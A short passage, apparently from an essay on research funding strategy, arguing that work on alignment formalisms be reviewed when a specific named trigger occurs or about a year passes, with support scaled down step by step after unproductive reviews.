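A trigger has to be specific enough that people on both sides would agree it had happened. "When AI becomes more capable" is too vague because it is true every month. The defender should also say in advance what result would count against the formalism. Otherwise, they can respond to each disappointing review by setting a new trigger. Someone also has to watch for the trigger. The single researcher is a natural choice for this, with an outsider doing the review.

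People can list only the events they foresee. Nobody in 1986 would have told Romans to wait for a discovery about the objects on which strings end. Reviewing on a set date would catch some of these surprises, so it is best to review a formalism when a named event occurs or a set time has passed, whichever comes first. Under short timelines, the set time should be about a year. At 100 hours per review, one person could cover the three formalisms discussed here in about eight weeks.

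When a review finds nothing new, support should drop by one step instead of ending. A team might shrink to one researcher, or a researcher's post might be replaced by an annual review. If several triggers have occurred and fair attempts have failed, even the reviews can stop, and only the record needs to be kept.
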